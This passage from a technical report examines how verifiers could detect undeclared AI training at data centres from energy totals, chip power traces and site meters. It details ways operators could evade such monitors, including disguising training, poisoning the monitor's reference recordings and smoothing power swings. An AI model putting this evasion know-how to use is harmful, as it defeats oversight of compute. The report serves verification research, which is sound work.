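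The amount of undeclared computing that could go unseen is probably below the top of that range. The time limit uses published peak rates, but the A100 in these tests reached only 247 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 308 trillion 8-bit ones. At those speeds, γ falls from 2 to 1.25 and β from 1.16 to 0.91. The hidden operations in the headline case also multiply zeros, so their results would be useless to an operator.

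On the other hand, 0.41 is only the highest value the test runs reached, and a determined operator might exceed it. Even at 0.41, an operator could hide as many operations per chip in a 30-day month as the chip would perform in 295 hours of 16-bit work at its peak rate.

### What further knowledge would do

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more.

| What the verifier knows | What changes in the formula | Worst-case β |
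|---|---|---|
| Metered energy, and that the declared work ran in 16-bit format | – | 1.16 |
| Also that any hidden work is 16-bit | r<sub>h</sub> rises from 0.51 to 0.76 pJ; γ falls from 2 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Instead, the energy of the declared work, from re-running it at an observed clock speed | r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub> falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work resembles two measured language-model workloads | r<sub>h</sub> rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
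| Also that the chip was never in its cold idle state | ΔP<sub>0</sub> falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The 0.66 depends on a judgment about what the operator wants, because nobody can measure the number format of work they don't know about. Kimpson and colleagues argue that someone secretly training a frontier model would almost certainly use 16-bit numbers, because training with 8-bit integers wouldn't produce a competitive model. That assumption is reasonable for the A100 but less safe for newer chips that support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the training of its V3 model.

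If the verifier re-runs the declared work on the same data, it can measure the energy directly instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ, based on the 2 to 3 percent differences they found between A100s. β is then 0.34. If the two sides used different kinds of hardware and the gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54. Even with no gap, β would be 0.26, because re-running the work doesn't measure the overhead. With the 0.05 pJ gap, β would fall from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also knew that the hidden work was 16-bit.

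**Restricting the kind of hidden work.** The biggest improvement in the table, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that hidden work is useful and therefore takes more energy. The 2.53 pJ figure is from the less energy-intensive of the two Pythia-6.9B runs described earlier.

That assumption is demanding. In the same group's tests, plain 16-bit matrix multiplication never took more than 2.19 pJ per operation, even with the chip's baseline power included. Hidden training made up mostly of large, efficient multiplications could therefore take less energy than this step assumes. For example, if it used 16-bit numbers and took 1.5 pJ per operation, the formula would give 0.12.

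The verifier can narrow the range of possible overhead by ruling out the low power draw of a cold chip, since a chip that works throughout the period can't stay cold. After the other steps, this lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059. On its own, it would lower β only from 1.16 to 1.12, because most of the spare energy in the headline case comes from the declared work. At 0.059, about 70 percent of the remaining spare energy comes from the overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of the overhead would lower β to 0.030.

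### Steps that no verifier can take today

The figures of 0.34 and below hold only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise the verifier doesn't know the voltage either, and the energy measured in a re-run could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Re-running the work would then reduce β only slightly, from 1.16 to near 1.

There are three possible ways to learn or fix the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues consider none of them ready for use.

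The chip could report its own clock speed in a form that the operator can't alter. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service already collects each chip's clock speed, but it relies on a program installed on the operator's machines. The service can also make cryptographically signed checks on the two newest chip generations it supports, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. As NVIDIA describes them, these checks confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but they don't certify how fast it has run.

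Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined a related idea, tamper-resistant counters that record how many operations a chip performs. Ansari says these still need research and development, and notes that the counters on existing chips were built for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) also assumes that current GPUs offer little trustworthy telemetry, and tests other signs of chip activity.

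The site could also lock its chips to an agreed clock speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that this takes a single command at the start of a job. But an operator could presumably unlock the chips just as easily, so the verifier would still need a way to confirm the setting.

A third option is to detect the clock from outside, since a circuit emits faint radio waves at the frequency it switches at. *Kraken* (2026), a study of how to steal AI models through such emissions, placed an antenna 25 to 100 centimeters from a gaming GPU and tuned it to the chip's core clock frequency. The chip's memory gave off a much stronger signal than its core. Picking out one chip in a rack of 72 would presumably be even harder.

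A verifier that could read the core clock might need little else. Liu and colleagues found that on NVIDIA's B200 the shared cache's clock follows from the core clock, while the memory clock is fixed. But the verifier would need continuous readings from every chip, because a B200 at its power limit slows down by an amount that depends on the job, and different chips settle at different speeds.

Re-running the work is also difficult in practice because developers won't hand over their models and data unless they trust the place where the re-run happens. Scher and Thiergart think a data center that both sides trust could require new AI hardware or very strict security. Even the headline figure of 1.16 depends on a check of this kind, because a meter can't show that the declared work ran in the declared format.

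### One chip model, at nearly one speed

All the measurements come from A100s in a single computing cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but the verifier would have to remeasure its inputs for each chip model. The A100 dates from 2020, and no equivalent figures exist for the chips now used for most frontier training.

Kimpson and colleagues also couldn't vary the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the tests of declared work. Their energy ranges therefore leave out the effect of most clock speeds an operator could choose. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) could set the clock speed on the same chip model, which offers 80 settings from 210 to 1,410 megahertz. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* reports that slowing the chips to 1,170 megahertz while training a Llama 3 model cut their energy use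 by 22 percent and lengthened training by 18 percent.

Suppose that the lower clock reduced both r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>h</sub> by 22 percent. On a rough calculation, the extra spare energy alone would raise the worst-case β from 1.16 to 1.38. But slower chips also have less spare time, and allowing for that brings β back to about 1.16. The untested clock may therefore not matter much to the headline figure when the declared work consists of heavy arithmetic. It matters far more to the steps that involve re-running the work.

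The trade-off is different when a model is generating text, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that lower clock speeds saved 20 to 32 percent of the energy for answers of up to about 4,000 tokens, and that settings above 1,590 megahertz made generation almost no faster. An operator could therefore save energy on declared work serving customers without using more machine time.

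The A100 measurements of declared work covered only matrix multiplication, so they also exclude text generation. The energy per operation of text generation can vary far more, so the uncertainty that can hide undeclared work could be much larger. Nobody has calculated β for a chip whose declared work is serving customers.

Another limitation is that the energy readings came from a counter on the chip. That is fine for a laboratory test, but a verifier would use an external meter, which also measures power-supply losses, fans and the rest of the server. Each adds to the uncertainty about overhead. An extra 40 watts per chip would raise the headline β from 1.16 to 1.28 and nearly double the lowest figure, from 0.059 to 0.11, because that figure depends mostly on overhead.

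The formula uses only the energy total because a detailed power record would add no information about the amount of work if the energy per operation could vary freely from moment to moment. Real chips can't change their power draw completely freely, so a verifier who modeled those constraints could probably narrow the range. Detailed records may also help identify the type of work, which is the subject of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026).

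### From one chip to a whole site

No version of the formula yet covers many chips behind one meter. Each chip has its own declared utilization and spare time, and the operator decides how to divide the work among the chips. Kimpson and colleagues describe the problem as open.

Adding up the limits for individual chips doesn't work. For example, suppose the operator declares one A100 fully occupied and another idle. If each has its own meter, the busy chip has no time for hidden work and the idle one has energy for only 0.26 of its capacity, for a total of 0.26.

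If the chips share a meter, the operator can save energy on the busy chip and use it on the idle one. Together they have enough spare energy for 2.66 chips' worth of hidden operations, but the idle chip only has time for 2.0. That limit is almost eight times as high as with separate meters, for the same declared work.

A real site is harder to analyze than a group of identical chips that share only a meter. It has several chip models running different jobs in different formats, and the energy used by its shared cooling and power equipment varies with the weather and the load. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip site, not knowing whether the power usage effectiveness was 1.05 or 1.15 left a range of about 455,000 kilowatt-hours in the month, or 63 watts per chip. The A100 calculation allows 41.2 watts for overhead.

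The size of the site matters too, because β is a ratio while legal limits on training are absolute numbers of operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the single-chip figures held on average across 10,000 A100s. With a β of 1.16, an operator could hide up to 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations over 30 days, close to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. With a β of 0.059, the operator could hide up to 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the same period, and could exceed the strictest proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in just over two months. At a site ten times as large, that would take about a week.

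Baker and colleagues propose counting chip-hours with a separate meter for each server. This would prevent an operator from using energy saved on one server to hide undeclared work on another, but the chips inside each server, often eight, would still share a meter.

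## Telling training from serving by the pattern of power draw

Second-by-second power readings may show whether chips were training or serving models, because the two load the chips in different patterns. Even an exact energy total would not show this. Four studies tested the approach in 2026, three with measurements and one with a simulation. They looked for training of any kind, including further training of existing models. Telling customers' inference from researchers' inference is a separate problem, because both run a finished model.

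### Why training has a beat and serving does not

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators process different parts of the same batch of data. They compute, exchange results over the network, update the model's parameters and start again. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange finishes. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows, using data from a production training job, that chips draw close to their rated power while computing and can fall close to idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) reports an 80 percent drop within milliseconds for an H100.

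Because the chips pause together, their drops in power add up. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their power at the same moment, instantly changing the data center's consumption by tens of megawatts. Training clusters have grown since then, and *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the swings at up to hundreds of megawatts.

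This regular rise and fall is the run's iteration cadence. It often repeats about once a second (one hertz, or Hz), but the rate varies. In the job that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they say that power in some jobs drops only once every tens of seconds. Longer dips occur when the run pauses to save a copy of the model.

Each training step also includes a parameter update, which draws less power than the computation before it because it mostly moves data in and out of memory. On a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for, this drop in power is the clearest sign of training.

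The cadence is much weaker in small runs. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of one A100 by only a few watts out of about 370. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports that power stayed steady while its relatively small models trained and dropped only when the developers saved a copy of the model. A check that relies on the cadence therefore works best on large synchronized runs, which are also the runs most proposed limits cover.

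During serving, the power draw of different chips doesn't rise and fall together as it does in training. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the mix of prompt processing and token generation on a chip keeps changing, and separate copies of the model run independently. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training.

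Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 accelerators swings by 300 watts. In one synchronized training run, the site's power would swing by 3 megawatts. If the same accelerators served customers in 1,250 independent groups of eight, most of the swings would cancel out. The combined swing of independent groups grows only with the square root of the number of groups, so the site's power would typically vary by about 85 kilowatts, with no fixed rhythm.

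### Recognizing training on a single chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 accelerator and measured its current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. For each of 17 open language models, they recorded inference ten times and each of three training methods ten times, which gave 680 recordings. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip.

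They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It first identifies whether a recording shows AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It uses only features that describe the pattern of the current and don't depend on its size. It was right 97 percent of the time on models left out of the fitting. Accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a slower and cheaper instrument might work as well.

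The tests were designed so that every training recording contained at least one complete parameter update. A large training run with steps longer than five seconds would need longer recordings.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings a second from the chips' own sensors, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Given 30 seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they fitted it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was over 99 percent for every type.

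This tests telemetry more than power metering, since an outside meter can't supply readings such as memory use. It also depends on readings that the operator could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a signed channel that stops anyone from substituting old readings, and monitoring software that the operator can't replace.

An accuracy of 97 or 98 percent would also produce many false alarms if a verifier watched thousands of chips all day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip never used for training would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and 10,000 such chips would cause about 880,000. The verifier could raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but would then miss more training that was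 brief or well disguised.

### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training that looks different. Scher and Thiergart suggested that the verifier instead record what the permitted work looks like on the operator's own hardware, then investigate anything that departs from it. Kimpson tested this idea on an H200, using 23.4 hours of electrical current measurements taken about 200,000 times a second.

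The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a model to five-second windows of this work alone, then used it to score how unusual each new window looked. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold above which a window counted as suspicious. A new window began every second, and an alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

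On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training inside declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began. The other 141 set off a new alarm, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. It raised none in the 28 minutes when the chip was serving requests, but that test was so short that the true rate during serving could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.35 hours would mean about 1,200 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

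The reference, which is the set of recordings of permitted work, is also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt processing out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake.

A more dangerous failure occurred when the model had learned only token generation but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The model classed idling as unusual, which raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so there was no sign that it had failed.

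An operator could cause the same kind of failure deliberately by running training while the verifier records the reference. When training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the training that was hardest to distinguish from declared work. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the operator is complying.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the chips while recording the reference and spread the recordings over several days. In a separate check, a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29 percent of ordinary token generation on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run some known training to confirm that the monitor reacts. This training must resemble the kind an operator might hide, because a damaged monitor can still react to obvious cases.

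This experiment used only one small model, with 168 million parameters. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models under changing traffic, and the reference would have to include all of that work. Nobody knows how much recording that would take.

### Following the beat from a site meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter for a whole site could detect a large training run. They had no measurements from such a site, so they simulated its power. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which used it to study grid stability. In that model, the power cycle repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during communication. Ko and Zhu also mention grid-monitoring reports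 that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, which suggests that the cycle passes through a site's power equipment to the grid.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated two kinds of site. Nine-tenths of the peak power for AI work went to a single training run in one kind and to inference in the other. In both, eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the remaining tenth.

The cadence of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency fails because the run doesn't stay at one frequency long enough to produce the peak. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a five-step method that engineers developed to follow ships by sonar and that physicists have used to search for gravitational waves.

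1. Take five minutes of meter readings and subtract their average, leaving only the rises and falls.
2. Cut the record into 16-second frames that each overlap the next by half, which gives 36 frames.
3. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Divide each strength by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm. A frequency at the median scores 0, and one that is ten times as strong scores 2.3.
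4. Choose one frequency in each frame to form a path through the record. Add up the scores along the path, and subtract one point for each step up or down to a neighboring frequency. Find the path with the highest total and divide that total by the number of frames.
5. Report training if the result exceeds a threshold, which the verifier sets so that only 1 percent of records without the large training run exceed it.

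This simplified example has three frames and three frequencies.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The cadence speeds up slightly from frame to frame. A path that stays at 0.9375 Hz scores (0.3 + 2.1 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.93, and the other two constant paths score less. A path that follows the cadence takes a penalty of 2 for its two steps but still scores (2.3 + 2.1 + 2.2 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1.53. In a record of serving, the strong points are scattered at random, so the penalty for jumping between them cancels most of the gain.

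With 23 frequencies and 36 frames there are about 10<sup>49</sup> possible paths, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by keeping only the best path to each frequency in a frame, then extending those 23 paths into the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the tracker detected every simulated training run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cadence but only 23 percent of those that drifted by 0.4 Hz.

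A false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute record still means about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the records. They compared each record's score with those of 5,000 simulated records without the large training run. If a share p of them scored at least as high, the record got a factor of

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A record that beats all 5,000 gets a factor of about 35, while one that beats only half of them gets about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so two records with a factor of 35 are enough. Without a large training run, the factors average one, so if the records are independent, the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test raised three alarms.

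These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training matches published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real power traces. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy by giving it the fluctuations of one big serving system instead of many independent ones, which should make training harder to detect.

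The main tests also don't cover a site that mostly serves customers and hides training on a tenth of its chips. In a supplementary test, other classifiers detected a training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. In the earlier example, training on 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would make the power draw swing by 300 kilowatts, while serving on the other 9,000 would make it swing by about 80. The hidden run might therefore be detectable, but nobody has tested this.

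Very large runs could also have a cadence too slow for the tracker, which searches for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report cycles of tens of seconds in some jobs. A verifier can search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but would then follow changes in the cadence less closely.

### The meter this requires

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to capture a regular rise and fall.

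Averaging for too long is just as harmful. If the cadence is 1 Hz and each reading is an average over one second, every reading covers exactly one full cycle and comes out the same. The share of a swing that survives averaging is

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

where f is the frequency in hertz and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At 1 Hz, half a second of averaging leaves 64 percent of the swing and a full second leaves nothing. With one-second averages, the tracker detected only 32 percent of runs, even at 20 readings a second.

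Two readings a second can be enough even for a cadence above 1 Hz, because a cycle too fast for the meter shows up as a false slower one, which the tracker also finds. But many meters filter out fast changes to prevent such false signals, so a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

An electrical instrument can easily meet this requirement, but ordinary records don't. For instance, Google stores five-minute averages for its AI machines, an interval 600 times too long. The verifier would have to install its own meter or obtain readings that operators usually don't keep.

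### A probe on each chip or one meter for the site

| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Amount of evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 10 million | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy on training, inference and non-AI work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings on nine GPU types | 1 | About 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy on training or not |
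| Kimpson | Current into one H200 | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden episodes found; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | 20, though 2 are enough | 200 five-minute records of each kind per test | At least 96% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |

A probe on each chip can detect even a few seconds of training on a single chip. A site meter can detect training only if it is large and synchronized enough to stand out from the site's other power use, but one meter covers the whole building, and inspectors can seal it against tampering.

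Installing probes would be much more work. A site with 10,000 accelerators would need up to 10,000 of them, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the verifier would probably have to monitor the site continuously in person. The H200 NVL they tested is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but in most large training servers the accelerators draw power through a shared circuit board, so there is no cable to clamp. Nobody has tested using one probe for a group of chips.

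Fast readings can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, as well as text that users typed. A developer might reasonably refuse a probe that takes millions of readings a second but accept a site meter that takes two readings a second.

The current probes can't replace an energy meter either. They respond only to changes in current, so they don't measure the steady part of the chip's consumption. A verifier who used them would still need separate meters for the reconciliation. A site meter with fast enough readings could both tell training from serving and measure the energy for the reconciliation.

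### Attempts at disguise

Each study also tested ways to disguise training as other work. Most failed, and the ones that worked best made training much more expensive.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule based on the dip in power during the parameter update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. With a 69 percent reduction, the operator would need more than three times as many chip-hours for the same training.

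Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. When they designed disguises with full knowledge of the classifier, a version that hadn't seen the particular disguise was right only 43 to 87 percent of the time. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, the more relevant case for large models. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows for all five disguises in that study, although none had been designed to defeat it.

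In the site simulation, only one of eight kinds of disguise seriously weakened the tracker. The strongest version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute records, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of the runs. In experiments with a small language model, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. The increase could be different for a frontier model. Extra computing on that scale would also raise the site's energy use, giving the verifier another chance to notice it.

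These studies tested a limited number of disguises, which the researchers invented themselves. A government with a large budget and months to prepare might find better ones.

### Alarms with innocent causes

The tracker finds regular cycles, but loads other than training can produce similar ones. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. They tested three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, and all three labeled each of the five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time.

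Power draw can also rise and fall regularly during real serving. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of chips ten times a second during 405 serving runs. When a fixed number of requests was kept running, the requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then a new set replaced them. Power rose and fell with each set, at intervals close to the average time needed to answer a request. If a chip generates 50 tokens a second for each request, answers of 50 tokens would produce a cycle of about one second, in the middle of the tracker's range. Answers of 500 tokens would produce a ten-second cycle, too slow for the tracker to detect. Large batches of short, similar requests, such as automated tests of a model, are therefore especially likely to cause false alarms.

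Hardware can also cause regular fluctuations in power draw. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. Fluctuations from thousands of separate cards should mostly cancel out at a site meter, but other equipment could produce a single strong one. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep lists of the frequencies at which their instruments produce such signals, and discard anything that matches. A verifier could do the same for each site, but could then miss real training at any frequency on the list.

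Some sites may also be allowed to fine-tune models or run small training jobs. The tracker would detect these jobs too, but it would not show how large they were or which one caused the signal. The verifier would also need the total energy use, which gives only a loose limit on how much computing was done.

Kimpson's monitor has a different weakness, which is that it reacts to anything undeclared. It can't tell non-AI work from training, and it was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that threw away every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead inspectors to ask questions and may have a harmless explanation. The verifier therefore needs a way to follow up, such as access to job records or the right to visit.

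### Batteries and power smoothing

Even operators with nothing to hide have a good reason to remove the cadence. Power swings near 1 Hz can set off oscillations between power plants or along transmission lines, and faster ones can damage generator shafts. The problem grows with the size of the site, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that 2-gigawatt campuses are already partly in operation. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a limit a utility might set on fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The tracker's whole search range lies inside that band, so a site that reduces these fluctuations to protect the grid also leaves the verifier less to detect.

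Operators can smooth the power in three main ways.

| Method | How it works | Effect on the cadence at the site meter | Effect on energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Runs filler calculations when the chips would otherwise pause | Weakens it, by an amount the operator chooses | Wastes energy unless the filler is useful work |
| Power floor in the chip | Keeps each chip's power above a set minimum | Weakens it; at the highest floor on NVIDIA's GB200, swings of about 20 percent of rated power remain | 10.5 percent more in one simulation |
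| Energy storage | Charges during pauses and discharges during computing | Can remove nearly all of it | Small losses from charging and discharging |

Methods for smoothing power draw are already in use or close to it. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that Oracle tested on real training jobs. The company chose it partly because the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks wears out after one or two years, depending on use. *EasyRider* presents a prototype rack power supply that turns a sudden 80 percent drop in power into a gradual one over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply with a similar purpose.

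Partial smoothing may not hinder the tracker much, because it compares the cadence with other fluctuations and doesn't need a large swing. In the site simulation, it still detected training when the low-power phases were partly filled in. Detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent when the site's equipment suppressed 90 percent or more of the swing at frequencies near the cadence. Storage large enough to flatten the load completely would leave a site meter with nothing to detect, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this.

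Smoothing also makes it harder to reconcile declared compute with electricity use. Filler calculations and power floors use electricity beyond what the declared work needs, so an honest operator could appear to have used 10 percent too much. The verifier would need to know the smoothing settings, but an operator could exaggerate them to explain the energy used by hidden work.

A verifier can still detect the training pattern when storage smooths the load by placing its meter between the storage and the accelerators, where power rises and falls with each step. It could also meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the steps to flatten the load. Either is fairly simple when one large battery serves the whole building. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, and that would require a meter inside every rack. At the example site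 with 10,000 accelerators, that could mean about 139 fast meters instead of one, which would be much easier to install while the racks are being built than afterwards.

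## Whether research use looks different from customer serving

An operator can declare the right number of chip-hours but misreport research as customer serving. If the research was training, the pattern of power draw may reveal this. But a lot of research consists of running finished models, in which case the verifier has to distinguish research inference from customer inference.

### Research that is also inference

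Research inference includes research agents, evaluations, the generation of synthetic data (text that a model writes for training other models), and the sampling stage of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model generates many answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only the update is training, and the developer may do everything else with the same model, software and chips that serve its customers.

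Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give the most detailed public account in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which adds up the energy Ai2 used to develop its Olmo 3 models. They call the system that generates answers for reinforcement learning "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Its chips drew almost as much power as chips in the main training run.

| Stage of Olmo 3 development | Kind of work | Average power per H100 (W) |
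|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training | 620–649 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Training | 560–660 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | Training | 272–361 |
| RL, generating answers | Inference | About 600 |
| RL, updating the model | Training | 130–220 |

Ai2 also spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating synthetic data on a different supercomputer. At the average power reported by Morrison and colleagues, generating synthetic data and RL sampling together used about 3.2 of the project's 12.3 gigawatt-hours. Inference therefore used about a quarter of the energy, not counting evaluations or research agents.

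### How much computing is at stake

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

Suppose that spending tracks chip-hours, and that a company gives 33 percent of them to customers and 67 percent to research. To meet the 70 percent minimum customer share that AI Futures Project suggests, it would have to relabel 37 percentage points, or 55 percent of its research, as customer use. If the verifier could reliably detect training but couldn't tell research inference from customer inference, the company could relabel only its research inference. If that made up a quarter of its research, as in Olmo 3, the company could declare a customer share of at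 most 50 percent, well below the minimum.

That limit weakens as inference makes up more of research compute. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI that final training runs account for 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending at three major AI companies. The remainder includes inference, but also a lot of trial training. For Olmo 3, trial runs for the early training stages took about three-quarters of the 6.8 million GPU-hours used in development. A company whose AI agents run many of its experiments might have a very different mix, and none of these estimates separates inference from other research compute.

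### Daily and weekly demand

People use AI services more by day than by night. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a commercial inference platform. Throughout the year, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same daily cycle in 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service, with code-completion requests falling especially far in the early morning.

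Requests for a single model can be much less regular. *Prism* (2025) reports that request rates at two smaller providers were bursty and hard to predict from day to day. But a site meter measures the combined electricity use of all the models, so irregular bursts partly cancel out and the shared daily cycle remains. The daily cycle should survive this summing better than any other feature that might distinguish customer serving from research.

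The example site has 10,000 accelerators, which draw 0.99 kilowatts each when busy and 0.23 when idle. Suppose customers need 8,000 of them at the afternoon peak and 3,000 at the overnight low. If the rest sat idle, the site would draw 8.4 megawatts at the peak and 4.6 at the low. An ordinary utility meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes or every hour would easily show the difference.

An operator with a backlog of research would rather use the chips that customers leave free at night than let them sit idle. Research agents can run overnight, and most evaluations can wait until then. If research filled every free chip, the site would draw a steady 9.9 megawatts and the daily cycle would disappear. The flat load would show that something other than daytime customers was using the chips at night, but it wouldn't show what that was.

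It could also limit how large a customer share the operator can plausibly claim. In this example, demand averages 5,500 chips if it rises and falls evenly, which is 69 percent of its peak. Customers can't use more than 10,000 chips at the peak, so with the same daily pattern they can't average more than 6,875. A claim that customers used 70 percent of the chip-hours would be only slightly too high, so the verifier would need to know the pattern of demand quite precisely to show it was false.

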